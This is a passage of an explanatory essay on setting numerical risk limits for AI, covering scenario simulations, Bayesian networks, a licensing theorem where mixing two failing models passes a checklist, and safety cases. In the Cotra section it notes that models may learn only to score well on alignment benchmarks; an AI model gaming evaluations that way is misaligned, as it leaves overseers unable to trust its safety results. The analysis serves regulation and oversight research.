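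Capability thresholds are practical because testers can measure what a model can do much more easily than they can estimate how often someone will use it to cause a disaster. But the risk from a capability also depends on how well the company blocks misuse. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and one blocks 99% of misuse attempts while the other blocks 90%. Both models are over the same threshold, but the second company lets through ten times the share of attempts. A capability threshold can't be used to decide which block rate is good enough.

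### Scenario models and Bayesian networks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares two proposals for estimating the probability of harm itself.

A method by Murray and colleagues (2025) breaks a risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For each scenario, analysts estimate how often someone tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage results. They start from historical data, then ask experts how much a new AI model changes each number, given its benchmark scores. They fit a distribution to the experts' answers for each number. A computer then draws one value from every distribution, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times (Monte Carlo simulation). This gives a range for the expected damage per year. Barrett and colleagues have applied Murray and colleagues' method to cyberattacks.

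The range can be badly wrong if the inputs are linked but the calculation treats them as independent. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a three-step attack, and experts think an AI model gives each group either a 10% or a 50% chance of success at each step, with both values equally likely. If the computer draws the three values independently, the average is 2.7 successful attacks a year, with a 1 in 8 chance of the highest rate, 12.5. But a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If all three values are high together or low together, the average rises to 6.3 successful attacks a year, and the chance of the highest rate rises to 1 in 2. A limit of 5 successful attacks a year, applied to the average, would allow the model under the first calculation but not the second.

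Most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Accounting for links between inputs takes a lot of work, because even ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be linked.

The second proposal, by Jackson and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts affect others. Each fact has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the facts that point to it. The network is meant to turn a threshold into a measurable probability that triggers a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

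In a small network, an AI model's capability affects both its benchmark result and the chance of a serious attack within a year. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that the model is highly capable. A highly capable model has a 90% chance of passing the benchmark and leads to a 5% chance of an attack. Any other model has a 30% chance of passing and leads to a 0.5% chance of an attack. Before the benchmark, the probability of an attack is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 1.4%. If the model passes, the chance that it is highly capable rises to 43%, and the probability of an attack rises to 2.4%. This would exceed a 2% threshold and trigger the response.

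Such a network includes the links between facts, so it is better suited to the three-step attack. But the basic calculation gives a single probability, so analysts have to vary the tables to get a range. If the 5% could be anything from 3% to 8%, the probability of an attack after the benchmark is between 1.6% and 3.7%, and it is again uncertain whether it crosses the threshold. (A network whose tables contain sets of probabilities is called a credal network.) The tables also grow quickly. A fact that depends on ten yes-or-no facts needs a table with 1,024 rows. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are hard to use for attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

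Both proposals cover only the scenarios that someone has modeled. The workshop participants noted that many current methods may therefore give something like a lower bound on the total risk, while setting a threshold requires an upper bound. If a simulation of the modeled scenarios gives a 95th percentile of 1.5%, but those scenarios account for only half the risk, the comparable figure for the total risk is about 3%.

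Nobody can check models of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests building several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging the results, as climate scientists do. For a threshold, the spread matters more than the average. If one model gives 0.5% and another gives 3%, the average is 1.75%, which meets a 2% limit even though one estimate is well above it.

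### Passing by mixing two models

A regulator also has to consider how companies will respond to a threshold. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that sees only the models' test results, not their internals. They ask when it can design a market that every compliant provider wants to enter and every non-compliant provider stays out of.

In their setup, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a license from a menu. The license fixes how much the provider may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap. A provider knows the probability of each test result for its own system, so it can calculate its expected earnings, and it enters only if they exceed the fee. The menu has to meet two conditions:

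1. No license gives a non-compliant provider expected earnings above the fee.
2. For every compliant provider, at least one license does.

Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists if and only if the distributions of test results that break the rule form a credal set. This credal set contains the distributions that the regulator wants to keep out, whereas the credal sets in earlier sections contained the distributions that an assessor considers possible.

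The set of non-compliant models has to be convex because a mixture's expected earnings are a weighted average of its models' expected earnings. Suppose the fee is $1 million and, under some license, one non-compliant model would earn $0.9 million and another $0.8 million. A provider that tosses a coin to decide which model answers each request expects to earn $0.85 million. If neither model can recover the fee under any license, no mixture of the two can either. But if the rule counts the mixture as compliant, the menu is also supposed to make it profitable, which is impossible.

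If the set is convex and closed, the contradiction can't arise. Any compliant distribution lies outside the set, so a flat boundary can separate the two. That boundary defines a license under which the compliant provider profits and no provider whose distribution is in the set does.

A single limit on an average meets the theorem's condition. If one model fails on 3% of requests and another on 5%, every mixture of them fails on between 3% and 5%, which is still over a 2% limit.

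A checklist can break the condition. Suppose the regulator requires that a system give harmful answers to less than 2% of requests and wrongly refuse less than 2%:

| System | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 3% | 0% | Fail |
| Model H | 0% | 3% | Fail |
| Coin toss between G and H | 1.5% | 1.5% | Pass |

The provider has passed without improving either model. The same can happen when a regulator sets a minimum accuracy for each group of users, because a provider can mix models that do badly for different groups.

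One remedy is to extend the prohibited set until it is convex. In this example, the two limits become a single limit of 2% on harmful answers and wrongful refusals combined. The coin toss no longer works, but this limit also excludes an honest provider whose single model has a rate of 1.5% for each. Singh and colleagues instead suggest replacing the separate requirements with a measure that meets the condition, such as a weighted average over groups.

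It's debatable whether the coin toss is cheating. Users of the mixture face the same risks as users of the honest provider's model, and no test of the outputs alone could distinguish the two systems. If the regulator still objects to the mixture, the checklist probably didn't express what the regulator wanted. The theorem is most useful for discovering this before the rule takes effect.

Singh and colleagues also show how to build licenses from ordinary statistical tests. The provider earns the cap if it passes and nothing if it fails, so a non-compliant provider stays out if its chance of passing is at most the fee divided by the cap. With a fee of $1 million and a cap of $20 million, the test can pass non-compliant providers up to 5% of the time. With a cap of $1 billion, the limit falls to 0.1%. If the license allows a failure rate of at most 2%, this raises the number of flawless tests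 a provider needs from 149 to 342. The burden of proof is on the provider because the test starts from the assumption that it is non-compliant.

A compliant provider can stay in the market and still be unlikely to pass the test. An agent with a 1% failure probability has only about a 3% chance of passing all 342 tests, but its provider still pays the fee and enters because its expected earnings are $32 million.

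In one experiment, the researchers prohibited three distributions over three outcomes, and a provider used an equal mixture of them. The provider could profit from its license when the regulator tested against each distribution separately, but not when the regulator tested against the whole credal set. Another experiment used pictures of birds whose backgrounds were usually a clue to the species. A model trained to rely less on the background earned the maximum of 250, while one that often relied on it could not recover its fee of 15.

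The theorem assumes that providers know their own distributions, which is reasonable for common errors like these. For rare failures, a developer whose agent has passed 10,000 tests may not know whether it fails once in 5,000 uses or once in a million. The menu won't keep out a wrongly confident developer, who will pay the fee and enter.

### Should the numbers carry the weight?

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the probability well enough to compare it with a limit. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence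 even a few months ahead.

Cotra also worries that it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims, because companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could verify or falsify. If a company announced that its risk of losing control was below 1%, an auditor would have little to check except the company's judgment. On this view, companies should first make their evidence about risk transparent, so that others can develop standards from it.

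In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Cotra, in *Science and speculation* (2026), strongly disagrees with them about the risk itself but has some sympathy for their position. Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because its rules have to work for people who are biased and disagree. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. But scientific results can persuade people who started with very different priors, unlike a probability that depends mainly on its author's prior.

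The main alternative to a number is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to safety-critical industries and reconsider how it should apply to frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

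OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

The guidelines nevertheless include some concrete checks. Bu (2026) reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that someone outside the training team has to look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk independently, and write a dissenting report. The training team has to respond, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*,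 by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

None of these checks requires estimating the probability of catastrophe. A dissenting report can point out that the tests missed an important use, which is more helpful than disputing whether the risk is 1% or 3%.

But an argument without numbers has its own weakness, because it can hide how small doubts add up. Suppose a safety case depends on 20 claims, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are true is only 36%. If the doubts are not independent, the chance could be anything from 0 to 95%. Reviewers who call each claim "well supported" may never notice this.

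Numbers also make disagreements visible. Two reviewers can agree that a risk is acceptable when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million. A company that releases a model has accepted some probability of harm, whether or not anyone has written it down.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* treats the two approaches as complementary, with risk models supplying evidence for a safety case. This seems right, provided the numbers come from measurements. Developers can measure how often a monitor catches planted misbehavior or how often a safeguard blocks a known attack, and regulators can set numerical limits on those rates. Nobody has measured the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe in the next year. Estimating it can help people compare safeguards, but the developer should publish the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate so that others can calculate their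 own.

A very wide range is still worth reporting. If the evidence supports only a probability "between 0.01% and 10%", it can't show whether a system meets a 2% limit. The regulator then knows the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, and can settle that question openly before the developer asks for approval.
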